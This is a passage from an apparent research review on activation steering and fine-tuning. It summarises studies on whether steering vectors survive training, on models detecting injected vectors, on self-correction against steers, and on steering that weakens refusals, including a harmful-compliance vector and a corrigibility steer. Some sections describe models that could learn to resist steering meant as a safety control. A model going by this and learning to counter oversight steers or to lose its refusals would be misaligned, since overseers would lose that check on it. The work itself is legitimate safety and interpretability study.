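| 0 | Original | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| 0 | Trained | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
| −1 | Original | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| −1 | Trained | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| −1.5 | Original | 28% | 33% | 6.13 |
| −1.5 | Trained | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |

This is better evidence that the steer survived, because the vector has a large effect. At a strength of −1, it cut sycophantic answers by 30 points in the original model and by 33 in the trained one. At −1.5, the reductions were 43 and 46 points. The trained model was also correct more often than the original at both strengths.

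The evidence that training repaired the writing is weaker here. At strength −1 there was almost nothing to repair, since the original model lost only 0.08 points on MT-Bench. At −1.5 the original model lost 0.40 points and the trained model lost 0.39, each relative to its own unsteered score. The trained model led by 0.11 points at that strength, almost the same as its lead of 0.10 without a vector. One explanation is that the sycophancy vector has little in common with the crime and anger vectors used in training, so the model had little chance to learn to write well under it or to cancel it.

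### Why the steer survived

Whichever vector is added, the loss reaches its minimum when the steered model responds to every training prompt exactly as the unsteered original would, which means fine-tuning has completely cancelled the vector's effect on those prompts.

Stickland and colleagues explain why training did not undo the steer in practice. The training prompts were general questions, which look very different from jailbreak prompts, so the model could learn to ignore the vector on ordinary requests while still responding to it on unusual ones. Fine-tuning in general can change a model's behaviour in one context and leave it intact in another.

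The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that training stopped well before the loss reached its minimum. The trained model still lost 1.46 points on MT-Bench at −0.75, so the vector was still having a strong effect even on ordinary requests. If training only partly cancelled the steer on the kind of text it used, the steer would naturally survive on other kinds.

If the difference between prompts protects the steer, training should shrink the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions much more on ordinary requests than on jailbreak prompts, and longer training should widen that gap. If the steer survived only because training was short, longer training should weaken it on both kinds of prompt. Adding some jailbreak prompts to the training text would also help distinguish these explanations, since it would remove the protection that Stickland and colleagues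 describe.

### Traits meant for every prompt

The argument from different prompts works for caution because caution matters only on a small and unusual set of requests. A persona or writing style is meant to appear in every reply, including those to the ordinary questions in UltraChat. If the vector steers towards pirate slang, the steered model assigns a high probability to each slang word in such a reply, while the original model assigns it a very low one. The loss therefore penalises the slang just as it would penalise gibberish, and there is no separate set of prompts on which the slang could be preserved.

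*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) uses nearly the same loss to remove the influence of traits assigned by a system prompt, such as being blunt and brutally honest. These traits can change whether a model refuses a request. In one version of the method, the model with the trait prompt learns to match its own next-token distribution without that prompt. The training prompts include both harmful and harmless requests, so they resemble the test prompts.

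Before training, a trait changed whether Llama 3.2 3B refused or complied for 12.4% of harmful requests and 11.4% of harmless ones. Training lowered these figures to 8.0% and 5.8%. The loss weakened the trait's influence considerably when training and test prompts were similar, but much of it remained. These figures only cover refusals, and a style could be easier or harder to remove.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a related method, which trains a model to answer a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. This makes the model more resistant to such cues. When a vector steers the model's persona, training would fail if it made the model similarly resistant to the vector.

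Using training text that differs from the test prompts may not fully protect a persona either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on web data so that its answers under one persona prompt matched its default answers. This moved the two personas' internal vectors closer together, and when the model was later fine-tuned under the persona prompt, what it learned spread more readily to other contexts. Matching answers on one body of text can therefore change how a model represents a persona in general. The personas came from prompts rather than added vectors, so it is uncertain how far this applies to steering.

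The success of KL-then-steer therefore gives little reassurance that a trait meant for every prompt would survive. Short training might leave part of the trait in place, but each further step towards the loss's minimum would remove more of it. To preserve the trait, the loss needs either a target that includes it or a separate term that rewards it.

### Adding the trait to the loss

A method from September 2026 has such a term. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace the feed-forward part of one layer with a transcoder, a wider network that does the same job using many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, keep the rest of the model frozen, and minimise the sum of three losses:

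- With the vector on, how far the model falls short of the wanted trait.
- With the vector on, the KL divergence from the original model on a set of protected prompts.
- With the vector off, the KL divergence from the original on all kinds of text.

Cancelling the steer everywhere would lower the second loss but raise the first, so it is no longer the best solution. After training, Yu and colleagues discard the temporary vector and use an existing steering method to fit a new one to the altered model.

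The trait was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification. Yu and colleagues measured it as the average probability the model gave to the corrigible one of two answers. The protected behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which ordinary steering towards corrigibility badly weakened. The table shows results for difference-of-means vectors, using requests from datasets not used in training.

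| Model | Trait in original, vector off → on | Trait in altered model, vector off → on | Attack success with vector on, original | Attack success with vector on, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 → 80.3 | 78.5 → 79.5 | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 → 83.2 | 79.3 → 82.2 | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 → 81.5 | 78.2 → 84.1 | 32.8% | 12.3% |

Attacks on the original models succeeded 11% to 17% of the time without steering, so the new training removed most or all of the side effect. Steered trait scores stayed within a point of the originals on two models and rose on the third.

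However, the trait is also stronger in the altered models with the vector off. The vector's effect fell from 3.2 points to 1.0 on the smaller Gemma model, from 6.4 to 3.0 on Llama and from 8.3 to 5.9 on the larger Gemma model. Fine-tuning seems to have trained some of the trait into the weights, even though the third loss should discourage that. The comparison is inexact because the vector acts at a different point in the altered models. Vectors optimised directly for the trait showed the opposite pattern on Llama, lowering the trait by 2.6 points in the original model and raising it by 5.5 in the altered one.

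Yu and colleagues measured safety rather than fluency, and the corrigibility test needs no written answer. Their training also uses separate prompts for the trait and the protected behaviour. With a persona, both terms would apply to the same ordinary requests, and one would reward each slang word while the other penalised it. Training would then reach a compromise that depends on the weight of each term.

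### Adapting a model to an inserted sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers face a similar repair problem, but with no steer to preserve. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of feature directions, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. If researchers replace the real activation with this sum, later layers receive slightly wrong input and the model's predictions get worse.

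In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the autoencoder fixed and adapted the model around it, rather than improving the autoencoder as is usual. They trained LoRA adapters to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the autoencoder. This is the same loss as in KL-then-steer, except that the disturbance comes from the autoencoder instead of the steering vector.

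Training Gemma 2 models on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap in next-token loss. Training had not converged, so more tokens might have closed more of it. Training also reduced larger damage, lowering the loss of Llama 3.1 8B with seven autoencoders inserted at once from 7.83 to 2.78. Predictions improved on average but became worse on 37% of tokens.

Adapting only the first layer after the autoencoder gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers, which suggests that the repair is simple. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that briefly fine-tuning the autoencoder itself recovered as much as adapting the model, and that combining several such fixes added little. Karvonen concludes that they all correct the same easily removed error. Tuning the vector is the steering equivalent of tuning the autoencoder, so a test of recovery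 training should check whether a better vector would give the same gain without changing the model.

Training also moved the activations after the autoencoder slightly closer to the original model's, so at least part of the repair came from undoing the disturbance. In steering, that would mean cancelling the steer.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark then tested whether steering still worked in the adapted model. They took the autoencoder's features for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and steered with each feature's direction v:

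h′ = h + α(h·v)v

This scales the part of the activation that already lies along v, whereas most steering adds a constant vector. They measured how much steering raised the likelihood of texts about the topic and of unrelated texts, on a scale where the original likelihoods run from 0 to 100. The table shows how much these increases changed from the original model to the adapted one, with 90% confidence intervals.

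| Feature | Texts about the topic | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | +0.86 ± 0.82 | −0.84 ± 0.43 |
| San Francisco | +0.97 ± 0.76 | +0.06 ± 0.20 |
| Donald Trump | +2.50 ± 0.56 | +0.20 ± 0.40 |
| Covid-19 | +0.44 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |

Steering became slightly more effective for all four features, with no clear increase on unrelated texts. But Chen, Engels and Tegmark tuned α separately for each model, so a higher α could have made up for any loss of sensitivity to the direction. They also scored existing texts rather than text generated by the steered model, so they didn't test whether the model's writing was fluent.

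These steers were off during training, so the loss never penalised them. The result suggests that a model can adapt to an unwanted disturbance without becoming hard to steer. In KL-then-steer, the disturbance is the steering vector itself, so the loss does penalise the steer.

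## Models trained to report a steer became more fluent under it and easier to steer

KL-then-steer trains a model to write as if the vector were absent. Training that instead rewards a model for responding to the vector seems to have made several models more fluent under strong steering, although nobody designed it to. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, asked whether a model can learn to detect steering. People who use steering in safety tests usually assume it can't.

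### Learning to name the vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for 500 concepts, including hammers, courage and the German word for cat. For each one, they ran the model on "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the mean activation on 152 household objects. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They added the vector only at the last token of this prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model, with strengths from 0.5 to 16. The target reply was a sentence such as "I detect an injected thought about love."

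In three quarters of these examples, the model had to name the injected concept, sometimes when the prompt suggested a different one. In the rest, the researchers added either nothing or a random vector of the same length, and the correct reply was that there was nothing to detect. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions without a vector to preserve general ability. Training a rank-32 LoRA on the roughly 14,000 total examples took about four hours on one GPU.

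Cancelling the vector would make the reporting task harder. In the earlier toy model, a layer that always wrote (0, −4) would remove the only sign that someone had added (0, 4). A real model could first copy that information to another part of the residual stream and then subtract the vector, but the loss rewards fluent sentences that name the vector's concept while the vector is on, not this extra step. Fine-tuning to repair fluency needs a similar target, though the sentences used here are short and nearly identical.

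On 121 new concepts, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven models reported a vector when there was none.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also compared activations with and without the vector through the later layers of Gemma 2 9B. The difference gradually turned towards a direction shared by all concepts. Its cosine similarity with that direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) rose from about 0.2 at the steered layer to 0.75 at the last one. When they instead added the predicted final difference directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report a detection as with the ordinary vector. The vector's effect therefore still reached the output, at least when the model was asked about injected thoughts.

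Detection also depended on how the researchers made the vector. Gemma detected at least 64% of vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as a difference of means, but fewer than 10% of the others. It had been trained to report nothing for random vectors, so these results don't show how well it would write under an unfamiliar one. They do suggest testing any repair on vectors made by a method not used in training.

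### Steering towards wrong answers

A model that can detect a vector might also be able to resist it. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and chose a plausible wrong answer to each. They made a vector for each wrong answer and added it at six strengths from 4 to 32. They counted steering as successful if the model gave the chosen wrong answer.

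In all five models tested, steering succeeded more often after training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Model | New concepts detected | Steering success, original | Steering success, trained | Steered answers that garbling would have to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% | 39% |
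| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 15% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the result to fluency. At strength 32, twice the highest strength used in training, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent but disproportionately gave the wrong answers that the vectors pointed to. The paper gives no comparable figure for the trained models, so we don't know how much their fluency improved.

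The two improvements expected of a successful repair, better text and a stronger steered behaviour at the same steering strength, are linked because a garbled answer rarely contains the chosen wrong answer. Suppose 40% of a model's coherent answers are the steered one. If 45% of its answers are coherent, steering succeeds 18% of the time. If training makes every answer coherent, the rate rises to 40%, even though the vector's effect on coherent answers hasn't changed.

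The table's last column shows what share of the untrained model's steered answers would have to be garbled for fluency alone to explain each rise. This assumes that the vector steers equally strongly before and after training, that the trained model is always coherent and that garbled answers never count as successes. For Gemma, the share averages 64% over the six strengths. For Qwen 2.5 32B it is 39%, which is possible given the 55% at strength 32, but only if garbling was already common at lower strengths.

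Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suggest that learning to detect vectors may make a model easier to steer, and they cite Gemma as the strongest detector. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more vectors than Gemma, and its steering success rate rose only about half as much. Qwen 2.5 7B detected vectors nearly as well as Gemma and had the smallest rise.

### Other explanations for the wrong answers

The training may have just taught the models to name the concept a vector represents. The researchers made the vectors for wrong answers by the same procedure as the concept vectors, so a vector towards the answer "London" is also the concept vector for London. A model that has learned to say "I detect an injected thought about London" might also say "London" when asked for the capital of France, and the test would count this as successful steering. A persona or a writing style has no single name for the model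 to output, so the result might not apply to them.

Training may also have made the models easier to steer by weakening their memory. Even without a steering vector, Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1% after training, and its score on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A model that is less sure of the right answer is easier to push towards a wrong one. Gemma lost more general ability than any other model tested and also had the largest rise in steering success. The PopQA test has no unsteered baseline, so it doesn't show how often each model would give the chosen wrong answer without steering.

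Fonseca Rivera and Africa accept part of this explanation. They think the LoRA update overwrote some of what the models use to recall facts and refuse harmful requests. They also argue that detection didn't help the models resist the steer because the layers turn the vector into a report without feeding back anything that would counteract it.

The vectors also differed before and after training. For PopQA, the researchers made a new set from each trained model and scaled it to the same length as the concept vectors. This is a fair test of whether a trained model can be steered at all. But if training had taught a model to ignore the original vector, a new one pointing in a slightly different direction could still work, and the test wouldn't reveal the change. To test whether a particular steer survives training, researchers need to add the original vector to the trained model.

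A second test came closer to this. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used the original Qwen 2.5 32B to make a vector for complying with harmful requests, then steered both versions of the model with it. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each version complied with.

| Strength | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 34 |
| 8 | 4 | 37 |
| 16 | 13 | 49 |
| 32 | 19 | 55 |

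The vector clearly still works after training. Raising its strength from 0 to 32 made the trained model comply with 32 more requests and the original with 18 more. Whether the vector became more effective is harder to judge, because the two models started from such different levels of compliance. The same vector multiplied the odds of compliance (requests complied with divided by requests refused) by about 23 in the original and by about 4 in the trained model. The figure of 23 is very uncertain because the original complied with only one request at strength 0, but the comparison from strength 4 upwards also shows a larger increase in odds for the original. The trained model may comply more often mainly because fine-tuning had already weakened its refusals.

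This test provides little evidence about fluency. A program sorted the replies into compliance and refusal by matching patterns, so it could count a garbled reply with no recognisable refusal as compliance.

The steer in these experiments was also much lighter than most. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the vector only at one token, just before the reply began, though later tokens could still pick up its effect by attending to that position. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every new token, so the model has to keep recovering for as long as it writes. Factual answers are also short, which leaves little room for loops or rambling. Training on one-sentence reports may have made the models' answers even shorter, and so less likely to break down, without teaching them anything about steered activations.

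The control described earlier, a copy trained on the same text without vectors, would help to separate these explanations. But the detection examples would train that copy to name concepts that aren't there, so a copy trained only on ordinary instructions might be a better control.

### Scaling the update down

Some of the lost ability is easy to get back. After training, anyone can multiply the LoRA update, ΔW, by a factor s before adding it to the original weights, W:

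W′ = W + s·ΔW

Setting s = 1 gives the fully trained model, and s = 0 gives the original. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried several values of s on Gemma.

| s | MMLU | GSM8K | Vectors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 82.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70.9% | 78.1% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 67.0% | 66.5% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 58.0% | 33.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 51.1% | 13.0% | 95% |

Removing the last tenth of the update recovered about 30% of the lost performance on both tests without reducing detection. At s = 0.7, the model had recovered 70% of the lost performance on MMLU and 77% on mathematics, and it still detected about three quarters of the vectors. Much of the damage therefore came from the update being larger than detection required. A smaller learning rate or fewer passes through the data might have avoided some of it, though the scaling results don't test that.

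Fonseca Rivera and Africa didn't measure fluency or steering success again at the lower scales. Doing so would test whether weaker memory explains the PopQA result, and it would need no new training. If Gemma at s = 0.7 still wrote fluently at strength 32 and still gave the steered answers, its damaged memory could hardly be the main reason. If steering success fell back as the mathematics score recovered, memory would be the more likely explanation. Recovery training in general could also use a partly applied update, which might keep most of the gain in fluency while losing less ability.

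### Models that correct themselves under an irrelevant steer

Some models return to fluent, relevant text under a steer without being trained to, but they do so by dropping the steered content. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders and added them at every token of the reply. For each direction, they looked for the strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer would score an average of 30 out of 100.

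In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. A judge scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75. The steer still had some effect, since the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

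McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, and it is rare. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies. The judge counted a restart only if the model announced it, so these figures leave out any silent recoveries.

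The judge marked replies down for including the steered topic, so a better score here means less of that topic. In the PopQA test, by contrast, the fluent answers were the steered ones. Self-correction therefore resembles cancellation, except that it happens in the text and doesn't change the weights. It would be a drawback for anyone who wanted the steer to last, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that it could interfere with steering used for safety.

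Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so it doesn't need to detect the vector. McKenzie and colleagues took the opening of steered, off-topic replies and had the same model continue them with the vector off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved its answer in about 95% of those. On the same questions with the vector on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved its answer in about half of those. Leaving the vector on therefore makes a good second attempt less likely.

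Once the model is back on topic, its own recent text could help it stay there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 cases of self-correction, scoring text written under the steer in three conditions. The average score was 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. They conclude that on-topic context explains about half of the recovery. The remainder may be smaller than it looks, because all 447 cases were successful corrections, which favours the last condition.

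Some of the model's existing features help it correct itself. Switching off 26 features that McKenzie and colleagues had linked to off-topic text lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not lower it. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts led to a better answer.

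### Training self-correction with the vector off

Fine-tuning had the same effect. For the 38 questions, McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write replies that wander off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, without steering it, on these replies mixed with normal answers in nine proportions. They computed the loss only from the admission onwards so that the model wouldn't learn to wander. They then steered each trained model, again looking for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30.

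Models trained on data with more self-correction restarted their answers more often under steering. But the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat, even though the training data included good answers to the questions used in the main experiments. The model had learned when to write "Wait, that's not quite right" without learning to write a better answer while the vector was still on.

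The earlier test with the vector off suggests why. An unsteered model already corrects itself well when it notices it has gone off topic, so training without the vector practises something the model can do. It gives the model no practice at writing from steered activations, which is the difficult part. McKenzie and colleagues also allow that continuous steering may limit the quality of the second attempt, whatever the training. They stress that they tested a single recipe on one small model, and they name training under active steering as the next experiment.

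Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models were trained with vectors on and became more fluent under them, which fits the idea that exposure to steered activations matters. The comparison is weak, though, because one study added a vector at a single token and looked at short factual answers, while the other steered every token of a longer explanation. The recalibrated strengths are another difference. They make the first attempts equally hard for each trained model, which is the right choice for studying self-correction, but they also hide any change in how strongly the vector acts. Reporting the strengths would reveal such a change, since a model that needs a stronger vector to push it off topic has become harder to steer.

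Training a model under active steering could also teach it to overcome the steer. McKenzie and colleagues propose an experiment that would reward models for on-topic answers while the vector pushes them off topic, so a model that succeeded would have learned to counter the vector. Such training may also be difficult. In a post also titled *Steering Awareness* (2026), Fonseca Rivera and Africa say they had trouble keeping models fluent when they looked for ways to train them to reject a steer, because steering during training can affect the behaviour the model learns.

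## Training with the vector on can also cancel it

Some researchers keep a steering vector on during fine-tuning to reduce the steered behaviour afterwards. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while the model trains on text that would normally teach it that trait. They then remove the vector, and the model shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. These experiments show how fine-tuning changes the weights while a steering vector is active, although they were not designed to repair fluency.

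The usual explanation is that the vector supplies the trait, so the weights have less of it to learn. But if the vector supplies more of the trait than the text contains, training has to correct the excess. Suppose the model ordinarily shows a trait at level b, the training text shows it at level t, and the vector adds s. If training continues until the model matches the text, the weights learn a shift of t − b − s. The trait is then at t with the vector on and at t − s with it off. The table uses invented numbers, with b = 2.

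| Training text | Level in text (t) | Vector (s) | Learned shift | Trait, vector on | Trait, vector off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trait | 9 | 4 | +3 | 9 | 5 |
| Mild trait | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| The model's own | 2 | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The weights don't need to change when the training text is mildly affected, but training on the model's own text changes them to cancel the vector, as in the earlier toy example. Either result would count as successful prevention, because the trait ends up no higher than its ordinary level.

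### Learning facts without learning to make things up

In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi tested the method on a practical problem. Training a model on new facts can also make it more likely to make things up, perhaps because new facts and fabrications are both statements it previously had no basis for making.

Chen and Arditi collected 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and turned each into 20 short conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it raised the hallucination score too. They compared two ways to bring that score back to its ordinary level of about 20 out of 100. Steering the fine-tuned model away from hallucination cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and lowered MMLU scores. Adding the hallucination vector during training and removing it afterwards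 left accuracy at 79% and did not affect MMLU scores.

Because hallucination is equal in the two conditions, the difference between 37% and 79% is a fair measure of preventative steering's advantage. Preventative steering still lowered accuracy by 14 points, so the vector also interfered with learning the facts. We can't tell from this test whether the weights learned to oppose the vector, because the training text encouraged hallucination and the vector may simply have supplied it.

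### Training on the model's own text

In a second test, which included text that doesn't encourage the trait, Chen and Arditi trained the same model on three sets of medical conversations. One set contained mistakes that encourage bad traits, one contained normal answers, and the model wrote the third itself. During training, they added a vector for evil, sycophancy or hallucination at every layer, at a range of strengths, and they removed it before testing.

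Training without a vector, on either normal answers or the model's own answers, did not give the model any of the three traits. Training with a vector left evil at its ordinary level, which was already close to zero. It lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero and hardly changed MMLU scores.

The model's own text is the most informative case because an unsteered model has almost nothing to learn from it. With the vector on, the loss on this text is lowest when the weights cancel the vector. If training produces this correction, it remains after the vector is removed and pushes the model away from the trait. This would explain why hallucination fell below its ordinary level even though nothing in the text discouraged it.

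The post reports trait scores and MMLU but no activation measurements, so it is an inference that the weights learned an opposing shift. The later layers might instead have become less sensitive to the vector's direction. If the model normally expresses some hallucination through that direction, lower sensitivity would also reduce the trait with the vector off. Broken text could also lower the trait score, and MMLU wouldn't reveal it because it is a multiple-choice test.

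The size of the shift is also unknown, because a score of zero can't fall further. The hallucination result is stronger evidence than the sycophancy result. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, scored the same untrained model at 20.4 for hallucination but only 1.6 for sycophancy, so a very small shift could have brought sycophancy to zero.

The post doesn't report a trait score with the vector still on, which is the measurement that matters most for recovery training. If the weights had cancelled the vector completely, the hallucination score with the vector on would be back at about 20. A higher score would mean some of the steer had survived. This could be tested on the finished model with the original vector, without further training.

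An obvious way to repair a steered model is to leave the vector on and train on fluent text from the original model. This set-up is similar, so that repair could cancel the steer too.

### Direct evidence of an opposing shift

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 4,681 malicious answers while adding an "evil" vector at one layer, then measured the model's activations with the vector off. The activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers raised them by 5.7 units. Training with the vector on had therefore shifted the model against the vector, even though the answers were full of the trait.

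The trained model still scored 33 for evil, compared with 0 for the original model and 92 after ordinary fine-tuning. It had apparently learned some of the trait in a way that didn't depend on the vector's direction. Activations along the vector therefore don't fully predict behaviour, and a test of cancellation needs to measure both.

Optimism gives a clearer behavioural test because the original model already scored 77.7, which left room for the score to fall. Training on optimistic answers raised it to 88.7, but the same training with an optimism vector on left the model at 67.5 after the vector was removed. The model became less optimistic even though every training example was meant to be optimistic. Coherence was 98 with or without the vector in training, so incoherent text can't explain the drop.

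The formula above also predicts that the final level depends on the text and the vector but not on where the model starts. Grant and colleagues found roughly this for evil. At strength 2, the evil score ended at about 33 when training started from the original model and about 30 when it started from a model already trained to be evil. At strength 9, both ended at about 3.

They also measured whether training pushes the model toward or away from the trait. They used the gradient of the loss to find the direction in the activations that would reduce the model's error, then computed the cosine between that direction and the trait vector. A positive value means that training favours more of the trait. On the malicious answers, it was +0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it, so adding the vector reversed the push. By the end of the training run, the value with the vector on had moved closer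 to zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, as one would expect if the weights had offset most of the excess.

The reversal follows from the chain rule. If a vector v is added at every token with strength ε, then

dL/dε = Σ ∇L·v

where L is the loss and the sum runs over tokens. The loss is lowest at the strength where the total push along v changes sign. For the malicious answers that strength was about 0.75. Up to that point the vector supplies something the text calls for, and beyond it training pushes back. Strength 2, the main setting, was well past the minimum, and the average loss there was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without a vector. For text sampled from the unsteered model, the minimum should lie at zero, so a vector of any strength would overshoot.

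Training also shifted the model against a random vector of the same length, and the shift along that vector's direction was even stronger. The opposing shift is therefore not specific to vectors for undesirable traits. The model trained with the random vector still showed 98% of the evil that ordinary fine-tuning produced. An opposing shift changes a trait only if it is along a direction that affects that trait.

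A large enough shift can itself ruin the text. After training at strength 100, the model wrote gibberish with the vector off and scored 0 for coherence. A very strong steer causes the same kind of failure, but here the disturbance is in the weights.

The opposing shift is only part of how preventative steering works. Removing the gradient along the evil vector during training weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, and the size of the shift didn't predict how well the method worked across traits and models. The main behavioural tests leave the vector off, as the method intends, so they don't measure how much of the trait the vector could still produce.

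### An audit of three models

Preventative steering doesn't always remove the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. They added the matching vector at one layer during training, at strengths from 0 to 3, and removed it before testing. Without a vector, this training raised the trait score to between 89 and 100. The table shows the score after training at strength 3, and how often the models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

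| Model | Trait | Trait at strength 3 | Harmful answers, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2% → 6.3% |

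The trait fell in every case, but usually remained far above its original level of 4 to 34. Grant and colleagues had similar trouble with hallucination on Qwen2.5 7B, where even strength 9 lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. These results differ greatly from the fall to zero on the model's own text. The training text probably explains much of the difference, since it was full of the trait in both studies. Chen and Arditi also added the vector at every layer instead of one.

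Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly as the strength increased, and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any series. A model trained with a vector on can therefore write well without it. The audit did not test whether the models wrote well with the vector on, which a repaired model would have to do.

Refusals changed much more than these scores suggest. Training on hallucinated answers had made all three models far more willing to answer harmful requests, and the hallucination vector counteracted most of that, mainly at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96. A plausible reason is that the vector contrasts always answering with sometimes declining, so shifting a model against it makes the model more likely to decline. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and for each model at least two safety tests showed effects in opposite directions.

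Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, so the small changes could be noise. The falls of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are too large to dismiss as noise. They mean that training with a vector on can make the weights counteract everything the vector contains, including differences nobody meant to put there.

### Shifted activations and blocked gradients

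A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes unwanted directions from the activations during training and restores them afterwards. It aims to stop the model from learning a behaviour through those directions. Its developers used it on models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and found the directions by comparing activations before and after that training.

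The method removes each direction d by projection. This shifts the activation and blocks the gradient along d, because small changes in that component no longer affect anything downstream. The shift can resemble preventative steering. For example, if the component along a misaligned direction is normally −3, setting it to zero moves the activation 3 units in the misaligned direction.

The developers separated the two effects in a Qwen model and a Mistral model. They first subtracted the same component but let the gradient through, which worked almost as well as the full method on one model and not at all on the other. On the model where this failed, they then blocked the gradient and left the activations alone, which recovered most of the benefit. Training can therefore leave a model with less of a trait without teaching it to oppose the vector, so a lower score after preventative steering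 doesn't by itself show an opposing shift. A score below the model's ordinary level, as with optimism, is stronger evidence of one.

Blocking the gradient along the steering vector might also protect a steer during recovery training, because training would no longer directly push the model to learn the vector's negative. Grant and colleagues effectively tried this when they removed the gradient along the evil vector at every layer. Without steering, one pass of training on the malicious answers gave an evil score of 90.0. Preventative steering lowered the score to 23.6, and blocking the gradient raised it to 43.2, so about 70% of the reduction remained. Some of that may be because the vector supplied the trait during training, but some could be because the model learned to counter the vector along other directions.

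Without steering, blocking a single direction had almost no effect, and the model still reached 89.6. It evidently learned to be evil in another way. Concept ablation may have done better because its directions came from the changes that fine-tuning makes. A safeguard for a steer might likewise need to cover the directions along which training cancels the steer. Researchers could find these by running the training once without protection.

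### Training refusal to survive a steer

The clearest case of training against a steer is a safety defence described in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). It builds on the finding that many models depend heavily on one direction to refuse harmful requests. The direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. Removing it makes the model comply far more often, so the removal is a steer, and the training is meant to stop that steer from working.

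The training data pairs 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that look risky. In half of the harmful cases, the researchers remove the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. The loss is

L = −p·E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)] − (1 − p)·E[log P(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

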